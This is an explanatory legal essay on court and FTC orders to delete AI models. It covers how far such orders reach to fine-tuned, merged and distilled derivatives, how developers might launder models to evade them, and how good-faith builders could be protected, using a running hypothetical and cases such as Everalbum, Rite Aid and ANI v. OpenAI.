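# Court orders against AI models built on by others: good-faith builders, evasion and recall

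## How one model becomes many, and what a court can order

A model deletion order is a legal order to destroy an artificial intelligence model because of how its developer made it or because of what the model does. Lawyers also call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has issued or obtained such orders since 2019, mostly against companies that had trained models on data they had no right to use. Copyright owners and the State of Texas have since asked courts for the same remedy.

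The FTC's targets had mostly built models for their own products. Many models now reach other firms, which download them, adapt them to their own work and sell the results, and still other firms buy these derivative models without knowing their origin. If a court orders the original developer to delete a model and everything made from it, the order can ruin a business that did nothing wrong. But if the order covers only the named model, the developer may turn to model laundering, which means changing or re-creating the model so that the order no longer appears to apply to it. An order's derivative reach is how far it extends to derivative models and the people who hold them. There is very little US law on this so far.

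### From one set of weights to many models

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, on the connections between simulated neurons. Training runs data through this network and adjusts the weights until the network makes fewer errors. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, a law-review study of deletion orders, points out that anyone who obtains the weights can largely reproduce the model's capabilities without repeating the training. He cites estimates of about $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. At those prices, most firms would rather build on somebody else's model, called the base model, than start from nothing.

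The most common way to build on a model is fine-tuning. The builder takes the base weights and trains them further on a smaller, narrower dataset, such as clinical notes. If the base weights are W, the fine-tuned weights are W + Δ, where Δ is usually small compared with W. So a fine-tuned model contains the original weights in slightly altered form. Some builders store only Δ, in a compact file called an adapter, which works only when loaded on top of the base model. A firm that deletes the base model and keeps its adapter no longer has the original weights, but it can restore its product once it finds another copy of the base model.

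Merging needs no further training. The builder takes two or more models of the same shape, usually descendants of one base model, and combines their weights, in the simplest case by averaging them, as in ½W₁ + ½W₂. Both parents are in the result, though a line-by-line comparison of the files would match neither. Compression changes even less and leaves recognizably the same model. The builder rounds each weight to fewer digits (going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the file to roughly a quarter of its size) or removes weights that contribute little.

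Distillation works differently, and it causes most of the trouble for courts. The builder sends many prompts to one model, the teacher, collects the answers, and trains another model, the student, to produce similar ones. The student picks up the teacher's behavior, but it can have a different size and design, and no number in its file need come from the teacher. Inspecting the file will not settle whether the student also "comes from" the teacher's training data. The student was never trained on that data, but its training examples came from a model that would have answered differently without it.

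Which of these techniques an outsider can use depends on how the developer supplies the model. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, in *Talkin’ ’Bout AI Generation*, describe generative AI as a supply chain of eight stages, and they distinguish models that people reach through paid online services from models that anyone can download and modify. Anyone with the hardware can use every technique above on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, and the developer has no practical way to take the files back. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the servers of the developer or a licensed provider. Outsiders can't merge or compress it, and they can fine-tune it only if the provider sells that as a service, in which case the fine-tuned version normally stays on the provider's servers too. They can still distill it, because distillation needs only the model's answers. The provider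 can therefore shut off a hosted model within hours for every customer, including those who did nothing wrong, but models already distilled from it will keep working elsewhere.

### A running example

Suppose that a developer trains a model on unlawfully obtained data and releases the weights for download. Four other businesses come into the story.

Firm A sells software to clinics. It downloaded the model and fine-tuned it a year before anyone sued the developer. Firm B bought a small student model from a vendor without knowing that the vendor had distilled it from the developer's model. After the lawsuit began, an affiliate of the developer distilled a replacement model so that the business could continue whatever the court decided. Firm C started building only after the court published its order, using a copy of the weights it found on a public website.

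A and B are good-faith builders, meaning neither knew, or had reason to know, of the wrong behind the model. Each also has a reliance interest, which is the money and work it put into a product on the reasonable assumption that it could keep using the model. The affiliate is laundering the model. C is harder to classify, since it did nothing to cause the original wrong but went ahead even though it could see the order.

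A narrow order requiring the developer to delete the model by name leaves A and B alone, but it misses the affiliate's replacement, which is a different file with different weights. A broad order covering anything that originates in whole or in part from the unlawful data would include the replacement, but also A's clinic software and quite possibly B's student model.

### The wording of the FTC's orders

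The broad wording dates from the FTC's case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting company. *Opinion of the Commission*, written by Commissioner Noah Phillips, describes how the company worked with an app developer, Aleksandr Kogan, to harvest profile data from some 250,000 to 270,000 Facebook users and 50 to 65 million of their friends. The company had promised the app's users that it would not download identifiable information. Kogan trained an algorithm on the users' survey answers and "likes" to predict the personalities of people who had not taken a survey. The FTC's *Final Order*, of November 25, 2019, gave the company ten days to destroy the data and any "work product, including any algorithms or equations", that "originated, in whole or in part, from" it. The order also barred the company from benefiting in any way from information derived from the data.

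The order also required a sworn list of everyone with whom the company had shared the data or anything that originated from it. The reason was that, according to Phillips, other people or entities still had the data, or models based on it, even though Kogan and a Cambridge Analytica affiliate had already certified to Facebook that they had deleted the data. So the spread of data and models to others was already a problem in the first deletion case. The FTC responded by finding out who the recipients were, but it did not order them to delete anything.

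Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, came next. The FTC alleged that it had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in May 2021, gave the company 90 days to destroy every model or algorithm that it had developed "in whole or in part using" the biometric information of the app's users. For a fine-tuned model, this wording probably has the same effect as the Cambridge Analytica formula, "originated in part from". The difference may matter for a student model, though no one seems to have litigated it. A student can naturally be said to have "originated in part from" data that shaped its teacher, but it is more of a stretch to say that someone developed the student "using" data that they never had.

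The FTC's complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, filed in December 2023, concerned a face recognition system that misidentified customers as criminals. The problem was mainly how the company had used the system, so the case extended deletion beyond improperly obtained data. Two months later, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania resolved the case with its *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). Rite Aid had to delete the customers' photos and videos and, as quoted by Wilf-Townsend, "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". It also had to instruct third parties that had received such material to delete it. That requirement goes further than Cambridge Analytica's list of names, but the duty still falls on Rite Aid. A third party that ignored the instruction would not, for that reason alone, be in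 breach of the order.

The FTC has not used the remedy everywhere it could. Its 2023 order against the camera maker Ring excused deletion where it was technically infeasible. The same year, it charged Amazon with unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings from Alexa devices. The FTC let Amazon keep the models it had already trained and only barred it from building or improving models with recordings that were due for deletion.

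Two of these three orders were settlements, though people often describe all of them that way. Everalbum and Rite Aid agreed to theirs, and Everalbum waived any right to have a court review it. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy, never answered the complaint and did not oppose the FTC's motion, so the commission decided its case by default. Only Kogan and the company's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, settled in that matter. (Wilf-Townsend calls the Cambridge Analytica order a consent order, but Phillips's opinion shows it was not.) It matters more that nobody argued the other side in any of the three cases. No judge was involved in Everalbum or Cambridge Analytica, and the judge in Rite Aid entered terms that both parties had proposed. The orders are therefore good evidence of what the FTC will ask for and what a company in trouble will accept, but poor evidence of what a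 court would grant over a serious objection, and no evidence of what it would do to a firm in A's position.

### What a plaintiff must show, and whom an order binds

When the FTC issues an order itself, it has a fairly free hand. Phillips relied on Supreme Court decisions that let the commission frame an order broadly enough to prevent similar violations in future. A private plaintiff who wants a permanent injunction from a federal court has to do more. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, the Supreme Court rejected the practice of granting injunctions almost automatically to patent owners who had won, and restated the traditional test. The plaintiff must show:

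1. that it has suffered an irreparable injury;
2. that remedies such as money damages are inadequate to compensate for that injury;
3. that an injunction is warranted, given the balance of hardships between the plaintiff and the defendant;
4. that an injunction would not disserve the public interest.

The third part weighs only the hardships of the plaintiff and the defendant. Firm A and the clinics that depend on it are neither, so a court can consider their losses only under the public interest, a looser heading that the defendant may have little incentive to argue well.

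Section 503(b) of the Copyright Act gives courts a separate power to order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of the articles used to reproduce them. The section provides that a court "may" make such an order, so the judge has discretion, and "other reasonable disposition" allows remedies short of destruction.

Under Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction binds the parties; their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys; and other persons "in active concert or participation" with any of those. All of them must receive actual notice of the injunction to be bound. The FTC's orders against Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum use much the same language. Active concert roughly means helping the defendant do what the order forbids, so knowing about the order is not enough. Judge Learned Hand gave the classic statement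 of this limit in *Alemite v. Staff* (1930), writing that a court cannot enjoin the world at large.

This changes the picture in the running example, because an order can describe a model without binding the person who has it.

| Who | What they have | Does a named-model order describe it? | Does an "in whole or in part" order describe it? | Does an order against the developer bind them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
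| Developer | The base model | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a party |
| Affiliate | A student distilled after the suit began | No | Yes, on a natural reading | Very probably, as an agent or in active concert, once it has notice |
| Firm A | A fine-tuned version from before the suit | Probably not | Yes | No, unless it helps the developer to evade the order |
| Firm B | A student it bought unknowingly | No | Arguably | No, with the same exception |
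| Firm C | A downloaded copy and a new product | The copy, yes; the product, probably not | Yes | Not through knowledge alone |

So the broad order is less dangerous to A and B than its wording suggests, at least while the weights are on their own machines. The plaintiff would have to sue them separately or bring them into the case, where they could defend themselves. If the developer hosted the model, Rule 65(d)(2) would protect A much less, because the developer would have to switch off the servers and A's fine-tuned version would go offline without any order against A.

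Firm C is an example of the opposite gap. It knew what it was building on, but the order does not bind it as long as it acts independently of the developer.

### Contested claims as of December 2026

Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025 that no court had yet addressed model deletion. That still appears to be true in December 2026, judging by the cases most likely to have changed it.

The most prominent is the *New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI over the use of its articles as training data. The newspaper's 2023 complaint cites section 503(b) and asks for the destruction of "all GPT or other LLM models and training sets that incorporate Times Works". Wilf-Townsend quotes an early 2024 count by the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson, in which four of sixteen complaints against generative AI companies explicitly asked for the destruction of models. But a court can order this remedy only if it first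 finds infringement, which the parties still dispute. In September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI's defense of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a license. The department said that rules burdening the American AI industry threaten national security, according to *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026). The consolidated cases against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026).

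The appellate ruling in that title is *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, which the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit decided at the end of September 2026. ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a legal search tool that would compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Thomson Reuters refused it a license, so ROSS trained the tool on about 25,000 memos that a contractor had prepared using Westlaw's headnotes, which are short editorial summaries of points of law in judicial opinions. The court held that copyright protected the headnotes and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use.

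ROSS's case faintly resembles distillation because ROSS trained on material made from Westlaw rather than on Westlaw itself. The extra step did not protect ROSS, but I would not rely on this for firm B's case.

ROSS knew whose work it was using, the memos carried over the text of the headnotes, and, as the court noted, the tool was not generative AI.

The decision does not address remedies. It came in a mid-case appeal on two questions, and the case now returns to Delaware for trial on the remaining issues and damages, as The National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* explains. ROSS no longer operates, so even if Thomson Reuters obtained a deletion order there, there might be little left to delete. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge found in 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. That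 case ended in a settlement.

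## The case for orders that cover every derivative model

The FTC's settlement with Everalbum included no monetary relief, according to a law firm's note from the time, Perkins Coie's *Everalbum Settles FTC Claims Alleging Deceptive Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. The commission cannot fine a company for an ordinary violation of section 5 of the FTC Act, the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Everalbum instead had to give up its data and its face recognition models. People who favor the broadest deletion orders start from cases like this one, because a company in Everalbum's position would lose very little if it could keep its models.

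Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote in his statement on the Everalbum case that the order would make the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He called it an important course correction because the commission had previously let violators keep technologies that "derive much of their value from ill-gotten data". His fellow commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, writing with Janice Kopec and Mohamad Batal in *Algorithms and Economic Justice* (2021), argued more generally that companies that collect data illegally "should not be able to profit from either the data or any algorithm" developed with it. Their message to a company considering training a model that way was "Not worth it." Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025) counts at least nine more settlements after Cambridge Analytica in which the FTC used the remedy.

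The order Chopra praised was broader than his criticism. He objected to companies keeping technologies that owed much of their value to unlawful data, but by his own description the order covered technologies "enhanced by any" improperly obtained photos. Much of the dispute over this position is about whether orders should also cover technologies that owe only a little of their value to such data.

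### What remains after a company deletes the data

An order to delete only the data leaves the model running. Tiffany Li, a law professor who calls model deletion "algorithmic destruction," uses the term "algorithmic shadow" for the imprint that training data leaves in a model even after the data is deleted. Wilf-Townsend draws on her idea to explain why deleting data isn't enough. Part of the shadow is memorized text. Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 distinct training examples from ChatGPT word for word, and language models have also revealed real people's names and addresses. The rest, which is harder to see, is what the model learned from the data. The model can use it to infer things that people would rather not disclose, such as their health or sexual orientation, even about people who were never in the training data.

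The shadow also has commercial value. A company usually wants unlawful data to build something, and it may not need the data once the model is finished. Wilf-Townsend adds that existing models help train new ones. He cites a face analysis project that trained its model on synthetic images, which came partly from models trained on real images.

Derivative models can inherit the shadow too, even a distilled student that has none of the original weights. How much a particular derivative inherits has to be tested, and sometimes it may be little. But the deterrence argument applies as long as the derivative preserves enough value to be worth keeping, and a developer that makes one after a lawsuit begins presumably thinks it does.

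### Why the order has to reach the copies

Some simple arithmetic makes the deterrence argument clearer. Suppose that unlawful data adds G to the value of a model, and that enforcers have a chance p of catching the developer. If they do, a court orders the developer to delete the named model, but the developer keeps a derivative that preserves a share r of the gain. Leaving fines aside, the developer's expected loss of that gain is:

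p × (1 − r) × G

A good distilled copy brings r close to 1 and the loss close to zero. An order that covers derivatives brings r to zero, at least for copies the developer controls.

Even then, taking away G is not enough to deter violations. If enforcers catch one violator in four, a company that breaks the law gains G and expects to lose only a quarter of it. A deletion order deters because it is harsher, taking the whole model, worth M, including the value that did not come from unlawful data. Breaking the law becomes unprofitable once the chance of detection, p, multiplied by M is greater than G. If that chance is one in four and unlawful data accounts for a tenth of the model's value, the company gains 0.1M but expects to lose 0.25M.

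Hutson and Winters (2022), in *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, an early draft of an article they published in 2024, accept that the remedy is blunt. They acknowledge that a company could have to destroy a model and start again merely because an outdated privacy policy failed to tell users that their data would train it, and that this would effectively close some companies. But they argue that companies will keep proper track of their data only when their entire AI business depends on it.

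Large enough fines or damages could also deter, but even Wilf-Townsend, who criticizes the FTC's broad wording, doubts that existing ones are set at the right level. Courts often refuse to put a price on a loss of privacy, and a company that pays may keep using the model. The FTC also lost one way of getting money in April 2021, when the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the commission seek injunctions in court, does not let it recover a wrongdoer's past gains. Wilf-Townsend thinks deletion survives that ruling because it takes no money and affects only future use.

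Slaughter and her co-authors cite *FTC v. Ruberoid* (1952) for the FTC's authority to order deletion. In that case, the Supreme Court said that an order need not keep to the "narrow lane" of a past violation and may "close all roads to the prohibited goal". This is a good argument for covering every derivative when a developer launders its model. If a court exempted derivatives that owed only a little to the original, the developer could merge the model with a clean one, then merge the result again, until the original's contribution fell below the threshold. The developer could not use dilution to escape an order that covered any contribution at all.

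Deletion also does not have to ruin the company. Everalbum's face recognition business continued under the name Paravision. In a compliance report to the FTC, Paravision states that the technology it sells was trained only on public datasets, images from employees who consented in writing, and images bought from suppliers contractually required to obtain consent. That is the company's own account, and a specialized face recognition model is probably far cheaper to replace than a model on the scale of GPT-4.

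### The comparison with disgorgement

Ordinary disgorgement makes wrongdoers give up what they gained, even if the victim lost less, on the principle that nobody may profit from their own wrong. It suits privacy cases because a company can often earn more from personal data than the person it describes could. In a 2021 speech that Hutson and Winters quote, Slaughter reasoned that because the FTC already recovers money from companies that sell products deceptively, it should also make privacy violators give up illegally gathered data and the algorithms they built with it.

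The comparison works for a model whose value came almost entirely from unlawful data, as Wilf-Townsend thinks was probably true of the Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum models. It works less well for a general-purpose model. Section 51 of the *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment*, an influential summary of this area of law, normally sets the amount a defendant must give up at the net profit "attributable to the underlying wrong". It excludes profits that are too remote from the wrong, and the claimant must produce evidence for at least a reasonable approximation of the amount. A court applies none of these limits when it orders a model destroyed because unlawful data contributed to it *in part*.

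Derivative models make the problem worse, because the unlawful data's share of the value shrinks at each step. Suppose unlawful data accounts for a tenth of the base model's value, and the base model accounts for half the value of firm A's clinic software. Then only a twentieth of the software's value comes from the unlawful data, but an order against everything derived in part from that data would cover all of the software.

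The disgorgement label is also in tension with the argument that deletion survives *AMG*. Disgorgement takes what the wrongdoer has already gained and normally gives it to somebody. Deletion gives nobody anything, as Hutson and Winters concede, and it survives *AMG* because it is forward-looking. A judge who accepts it on that basis will want to know what future harm it prevents, and saying that the company doesn't deserve its gains doesn't answer that question.

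### The fruit of the poisonous tree

Christina Lee also connects these orders with a rule of American criminal procedure. Courts generally exclude evidence police obtained through an illegal search. Under the "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine, they also exclude further evidence police found by exploiting that search.

In *Silverthorne Lumber v. United States* (1920), federal officers illegally seized a company's papers and copied them before a court made them return the originals. Prosecutors then used what they had learned to subpoena the same papers. The Supreme Court would not allow it, since returning the papers meant little if the government could keep using the knowledge. A developer that deletes its dataset but keeps the model trained on it is doing something similar.

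One limit on the doctrine comes from *Silverthorne* itself, where Justice Holmes wrote that the government may still prove the same facts if it learns them from an independent source. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), agents illegally entered a warehouse, saw bales of marijuana, and later got a search warrant without mentioning the entry. The Supreme Court held that the bales were admissible if the warrant was genuinely independent of what the agents had seen.

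Evidence may also be admissible because its link to the illegality has become too weak, which lawyers call attenuation. In *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), agents unlawfully arrested a man who, several days after his release, returned voluntarily and made a statement. The Court let prosecutors use it and said evidence is not tainted merely because it would not have been found without the illegal conduct. In *Brown v. Illinois* (1975), the Court told judges to consider the time that had passed, any intervening events, and how flagrant the misconduct was.

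Applied to models, the independent-source limit would protect whatever a builder or developer obtained lawfully, including what A's software learned from A's own clinical notes. It might also protect most of what a very large model can do, if the developer could show that the model would have learned it without the unlawful data. Attenuation would depend on the history of each derivative. The developer's affiliate deliberately distilled its replacement model after the lawsuit began, so that model would remain tainted. Firm B could point to its purchase from a vendor and its good faith. The FTC's "in whole or in part" formula includes neither limit, so anyone who relies on the poisonous-tree analogy should accept a narrower order.

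The analogy is even weaker against firms like B, because the exclusionary rule targets the government's own misconduct. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), private individuals stole a man's papers and passed them to the Justice Department. The Supreme Court allowed the government to use them because no official had taken part in the theft.

### Wrongful improvers

In 2022, Emma Elder proposed a different comparison, to a "wrongful improver" who knowingly builds with someone else's materials. Wilf-Townsend contrasts this person with someone who takes another person's lumber by mistake and builds something valuable from it, who can often keep the result and pay for the lumber. Courts are much more willing to stop a wrongful improver from using the improved property and to award it to the original owner. By the same reasoning, a developer that knew its data was unlawful should get no credit for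 the millions it then spent on training.

This principle handles the attribution problem better than disgorgement does. A knowing wrongdoer forfeits the value it added, so a court does not have to separate that value from the value of the raw materials. The principle is also narrower than the FTC's wording, because it does not support deletion against a developer that honestly misjudged an unsettled question of copyright law.

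Wilf-Townsend agrees that deliberate or repeated violations can justify a deletion order that would otherwise be disproportionate. One of his examples is Amazon in the Alexa case. According to the FTC, Amazon found several times over a period of years that it had failed to delete location data as customers had asked, and each time it failed to fix the problem. Yet the FTC let Amazon keep its existing models, even though Amazon would have been a good candidate for a deletion order if knowledge were the test.

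### The "no bad bytes" objection

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's wording a "no bad bytes" rule. He argues that, under its logic, OpenAI could lose its main models because of one unlawfully used 500-word blog post. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At his rate of 100 tokens per 75 words, the post would be about 667 tokens, while GPT-4 reportedly trained on 13 trillion. If every token contributed equally, the post would account for roughly one part in 20 billion of the model's value.

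Some tokens contribute more than others, and a small dataset of unusual quality can matter a great deal, but no sensible adjustment would close a gap of that size for an ordinary blog post. Deterrence can justify a penalty much larger than the gain when most violators escape, but it would justify this one only if the chance of detection were about one in 20 billion.

A rule this harsh would also discourage useful work, because few people would invest in a large model they could lose over one stray document. And it would let someone with a claim worth a few hundred dollars threaten a company's most valuable asset and settle for far more than the harm they suffered. The FTC might choose not to bring such a case, but a private plaintiff has little reason to hold back.

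Wilf-Townsend proposes that courts first roughly estimate the model's value and how much of that value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is probably appropriate. If not, the court should consider how culpable the developer was, how much continuing harm the model would cause, and whether a lesser remedy, such as filtering its outputs, would be enough.

Supporters of broad orders can reply that even a rough estimate of the unlawful data's contribution may be very hard to get. One established method of valuing data, the Shapley value, averages the difference that a dataset makes when added to every possible combination of the others. Ten datasets form 1,023 combinations. Training a separate model on each, at the estimated $78 million for GPT-4, would cost about $80 billion. Researchers have developed cheaper approximations, but the developer usually controls the training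 records and weights that these methods need. Hutson and Winters stress that these harms are hard to trace and that enforcers know far less than the companies they investigate. If plaintiffs had to prove the exact contribution of the unlawful data, a developer could benefit from keeping bad records. A rule that covers every derivative model avoids this problem and lets developers know in advance what they stand to lose.

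This is a good reply to anyone who demands exact tracing, but Wilf-Townsend does not demand it. Disgorgement law already handles the remaining uncertainty, because section 51 puts the risk of error on the defendant once the claimant has produced a reasonable approximation. A court could go further and presume that an unlawfully trained model owes all its value to the violation unless the developer proves otherwise. A developer with good records could then keep its model in the case of the 500-word blog post, while one that had destroyed its records could not. The court would also have to deny this defense to a developer that made a derivative to evade the case, because otherwise dilution would become worthwhile again. With that exception, the presumption would keep most of the bright line's deterrent effect while destroying much less value.

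### From the wrongdoer to a stranger

None of this yet justifies taking a model from A or B. Slaughter's principle concerns companies that collect data illegally, and Elder's concerns people who knew they were using someone else's property. Even the presumption about records makes sense only against the developer, since B has never seen the teacher's training data and so could not rebut the presumption. Hutson and Winters define the remedy more broadly, as the destruction of data, models and other work products created or shaped by illegal means, whoever has them. But their main reasons for it are deterrence and accountability, which are reasons to be strict with the company that broke the law.

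Deterrence can extend to buyers, up to a point. If A and B risked losing their products, they would ask harder questions about where a model came from, and developers that used unlawful data would find fewer customers. This works only if buyers can get answers. Wilf-Townsend describes the supply chains behind AI models as long and opaque, and notes that dataset providers often give flawed accounts of what their datasets contain. A buyer that checked everything it could and still lost its product would mostly learn not to build on other people's models. The loss would do little harm to the original developer unless the buyer could sue for it. This is close to Christina Lee's main criticism of deletion, that it often burdens innocent parties and places very little burden on the blameworthy.

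Property law offers a broader basis for such orders, because owners can sometimes recover from whoever has their property. In *Wooden-Ware v. United States* (1882), a company had innocently bought timber that trespassers had knowingly cut on public land. The timber was worth about $60 where it was cut and $850 by the time the company bought it, and the Supreme Court made the company pay the $850. But the United States had owned the timber all along, and a person does not own a model's weights merely because their photo or article was in the training set. The company also had to pay money, not destroy its stock.

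Continuing harm may be a better premise. If A's software can still reveal private information from the unlawful data, it can harm the people it exposes even if A is innocent. That would be a reason to act against A's copy, but it depends on what the copy does, which we can't tell from its origin alone.

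## The case for sparing businesses that built in good faith

The closest real example of an order against a company in A's or B's position comes from South Korea. In January 2025 the country's privacy regulator found that KakaoPay and Apple Pay had passed the personal information of about 40 million KakaoPay users to Alipay without proper consent. Alipay had used this information to build a model that rated how likely a user was to have insufficient funds. Lee reports that the regulator fined KakaoPay and Apple Pay and ordered Alipay to destroy the model.

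Alipay was much closer to the data than A or B, because it received the data directly and trained the model itself. Still, the companies that sent the data paid fines while the company that received it lost its model, and people who would spare good-faith builders object to dividing the penalties that way. The FTC has also sought deletion by companies that received data from a violator. In 2024 it settled with Avast, which makes antivirus software, and Cerebral, a telehealth company, and required both to tell third parties to delete the data they had received. One of the two orders also covered models and algorithms made from the data. Lee concludes that the FTC no longer limits the remedy to whoever committed the violation.

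### What an innocent recipient owes

Lee's main argument comes from the law of disgorgement. In her example, an embezzler who invests $100,000 of an employer's money in property that rises in value to $150,000 may have to give up the full $150,000, because people are less likely to embezzle if they know they can't keep the profit.

That reason does not apply when the person holding the benefit did nothing wrong. Under sections 50 and 51 of the Restatement of Restitution, an innocent recipient, meaning someone enriched by another person's misconduct, does not have to hand over all the profit. They owe only the amount set by "the standard that yields the smallest liability in restitution" (Restatement, quoted in Lee). That amount may be more than zero, so the rule is not a complete exemption.

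Suppose A's clinic software is worth $2 million and, as before, a twentieth of its value ($100,000) comes from the unlawful data. Suppose also that a fair license fee for A's use of the data would have been $5,000. A knowing wrongdoer might have to give up the $100,000. If those were the only two ways to measure the benefit, an innocent recipient would owe $5,000. An order to delete everything derived from the data could cost A the full $2 million, 400 times the license fee.

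The Restatement supports Lee only by analogy, however. She says only that businesses relying on a model are "more akin to" innocent recipients than to conscious wrongdoers, and the Restatement's rule covers how much money someone owes for a benefit, not whether they may go on doing something that injures another person. US copyright law treats these two questions separately. A court may reduce statutory damages to as little as $200 for an infringer who had no reason to know of the infringement, but innocence is not a defense to infringement and does not rule out an injunction. If a court found that A's model itself contained an infringing copy, A could not keep it just by citing section 50. Lee's argument is strongest where the only reason for deletion is that somebody profited from a wrong.

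### Orders that cost the wrongdoer nothing

Lee also argues that deletion can have no effect on the wrongdoer, as she thinks happened with Rite Aid. Other companies had developed the face recognition technology, and Rite Aid was not in the business of building models from the images it collected. In her view, the duty to delete any such models was therefore no burden to it.

The clause also did not address what Rite Aid had done wrong. According to Lee's summary of the FTC's complaint, 80 percent of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but most of the stores with the system were in other areas. An employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In another case, the company called the police on a Black woman whom the system had matched with a picture of "a white lady with blonde hair". Lee points out that even a perfectly accurate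 system would not have stopped employees from overreacting or the company from watching some neighborhoods more closely than others.

The order as a whole did burden Rite Aid, because it also banned the company from using face recognition for five years. Lee is not sure that any model covered by the deletion clause existed. If none did, the clause hurt no third party either. The case is good evidence that deletion can be useless as a deterrent, but it does not show an innocent business being harmed for a guilty one's misconduct.

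One of Lee's hypothetical cases comes closer. A data supplier knowingly breaks the law, assures a developer that it collected everything lawfully, and sells the data. The developer spends money training a model on it. A deletion order destroys the developer's investment, but the supplier never owned the model and keeps its fee unless the developer can sue to recover the loss. If the developer in turn assures A that its model is lawful, A is in the same position as the developer.

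The same thing can happen when a court acts against a model because of what it does. Lee imagines a résumé-screening tool and an email summarizer that both use the same language model. The screening tool discriminates by gender, while the summarizer works well. Deleting the model would disable both, even though an injunction against the screening tool would stop the discrimination.

### Third parties and the balance of hardships

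A judge can already consider A's losses under the public-interest part of the *eBay* test, but only if somebody raises them. Wilf-Townsend wants courts to consider third parties whenever they weigh the hardships of a deletion order. Many outside businesses may have built the model into their operations, or it may have scientific or medical value. Third parties' interests can also favor deletion, since a model that reveals private information may injure many people who never sued.

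He does not treat the two sides as equals, though, because the defendant has broken the law. In the property disputes he uses as a guide, courts usually require a large disparity in hardship before they refuse an injunction.

If courts weigh the harm to businesses that built on a model, a developer has an incentive to get its model into thousands of products before anyone sues, because it can then cite its customers as a reason to leave the model alone. Wilf-Townsend notes this problem with open-weight models. Once copies are widespread, deletion may do little for the plaintiff, which weighs against ordering it, but it may also be unfair to let the defendant benefit from having spread the model so widely. He leaves the answer to the facts of each case.

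When A has downloaded the weights, a court can avoid much of the difficulty by treating A's hardship as a reason to protect A, but not as a reason to let the developer keep distributing the model. The court can't make that separation when the developer hosts the model, because A can continue only if the developer is allowed to keep running it.

### How a small claim gets the bargaining power of a large asset

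Wilf-Townsend worries that a small claim could threaten a company's most valuable asset, a problem known in law and economics as hold-up. He describes the resulting payment as a tax on the developer's continued existence.

The effect is easy to calculate if we ignore legal costs. Let h be what deletion is worth to the claimant, V what the model is worth to its owner, and q the chance that a court orders deletion. The claimant should accept any settlement above q × h, and the owner should be willing to pay up to q × V. If they meet in the middle, the settlement is:

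q × (h + V) / 2

If a claim is worth $1,000, the model is worth $100 million, and there is a 1 percent chance that a court orders the model deleted, the claimant should accept anything above $10 and the owner should pay up to $1 million. Splitting the difference, they would settle for about $500,000. If the court could award only damages, the claimant could never get more than $1,000.

If orders also reached businesses that built on the model, the claimant could demand payment from A, one of those businesses, as well. A 1 percent chance of losing software worth $2 million is an expected loss of $20,000, and paying one claimant would not protect A from the next.

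Courts have faced a similar problem with buildings that extend onto a neighbor's land. In *Golden Press v. Rylands* (1951), one of the cases Wilf-Townsend cites, the Colorado court said that judges may consider relative hardship and "should not become a party to extortion".

Wilf-Townsend accepts some bargaining over deletion. If most of a model's value came from the plaintiff's data, he thinks it reasonable for the plaintiff to win a deletion order and then sell the right to enforce it for most of what the model is worth. A regulator can't easily do this, since it would be taking money to let a company go on benefiting from a violation. Builders therefore have more to fear from an order won by a regulator, since a private deal is unlikely to save the model. Even when a private plaintiff wins the order, A takes no part in the negotiations and has to hope that the developer thinks the model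 is worth paying to keep.

The hold-up argument is weaker when a very large number of people each suffer a small harm. Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that the combined interests of everyone whose posts or essays went into a model could weigh heavily against its owner, and he suggests bringing such claims together in one case. In the formula above, h would then be large, and a large settlement would reflect real harm.

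### *ANI v. OpenAI*

An Indian court recently took into account the interests of people outside the case. In the Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI OpCo LLC* (2026), decided on July 24, Justice Amit Bansal refused to stop OpenAI from using the news agency ANI's articles while the agency's lawsuit continues. ANI had sued because OpenAI trained the models behind ChatGPT on its reporting without a license. According to Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC's OpenAI-ANI ruling*, the suit asks for a permanent ban on using ANI's content, deletion of the stored material, and 20 million rupees in damages. The July judgment decided only ANI's request for an interim injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the court decides the case.

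To get one, ANI had to show three things, and it failed on all of them: a prima facie case (a claim that looked sound at first sight), a balance of convenience in its favor, and irreparable injury if the court refused.

On the merits, the judge provisionally viewed storing the articles for training as fair dealing, India's narrower counterpart to fair use. He did not think ChatGPT had memorized the articles ANI relied on, because ANI had published them after OpenAI finished training. ChatGPT had apparently looked them up online when users asked, and its answers did not reproduce a substantial part of them.

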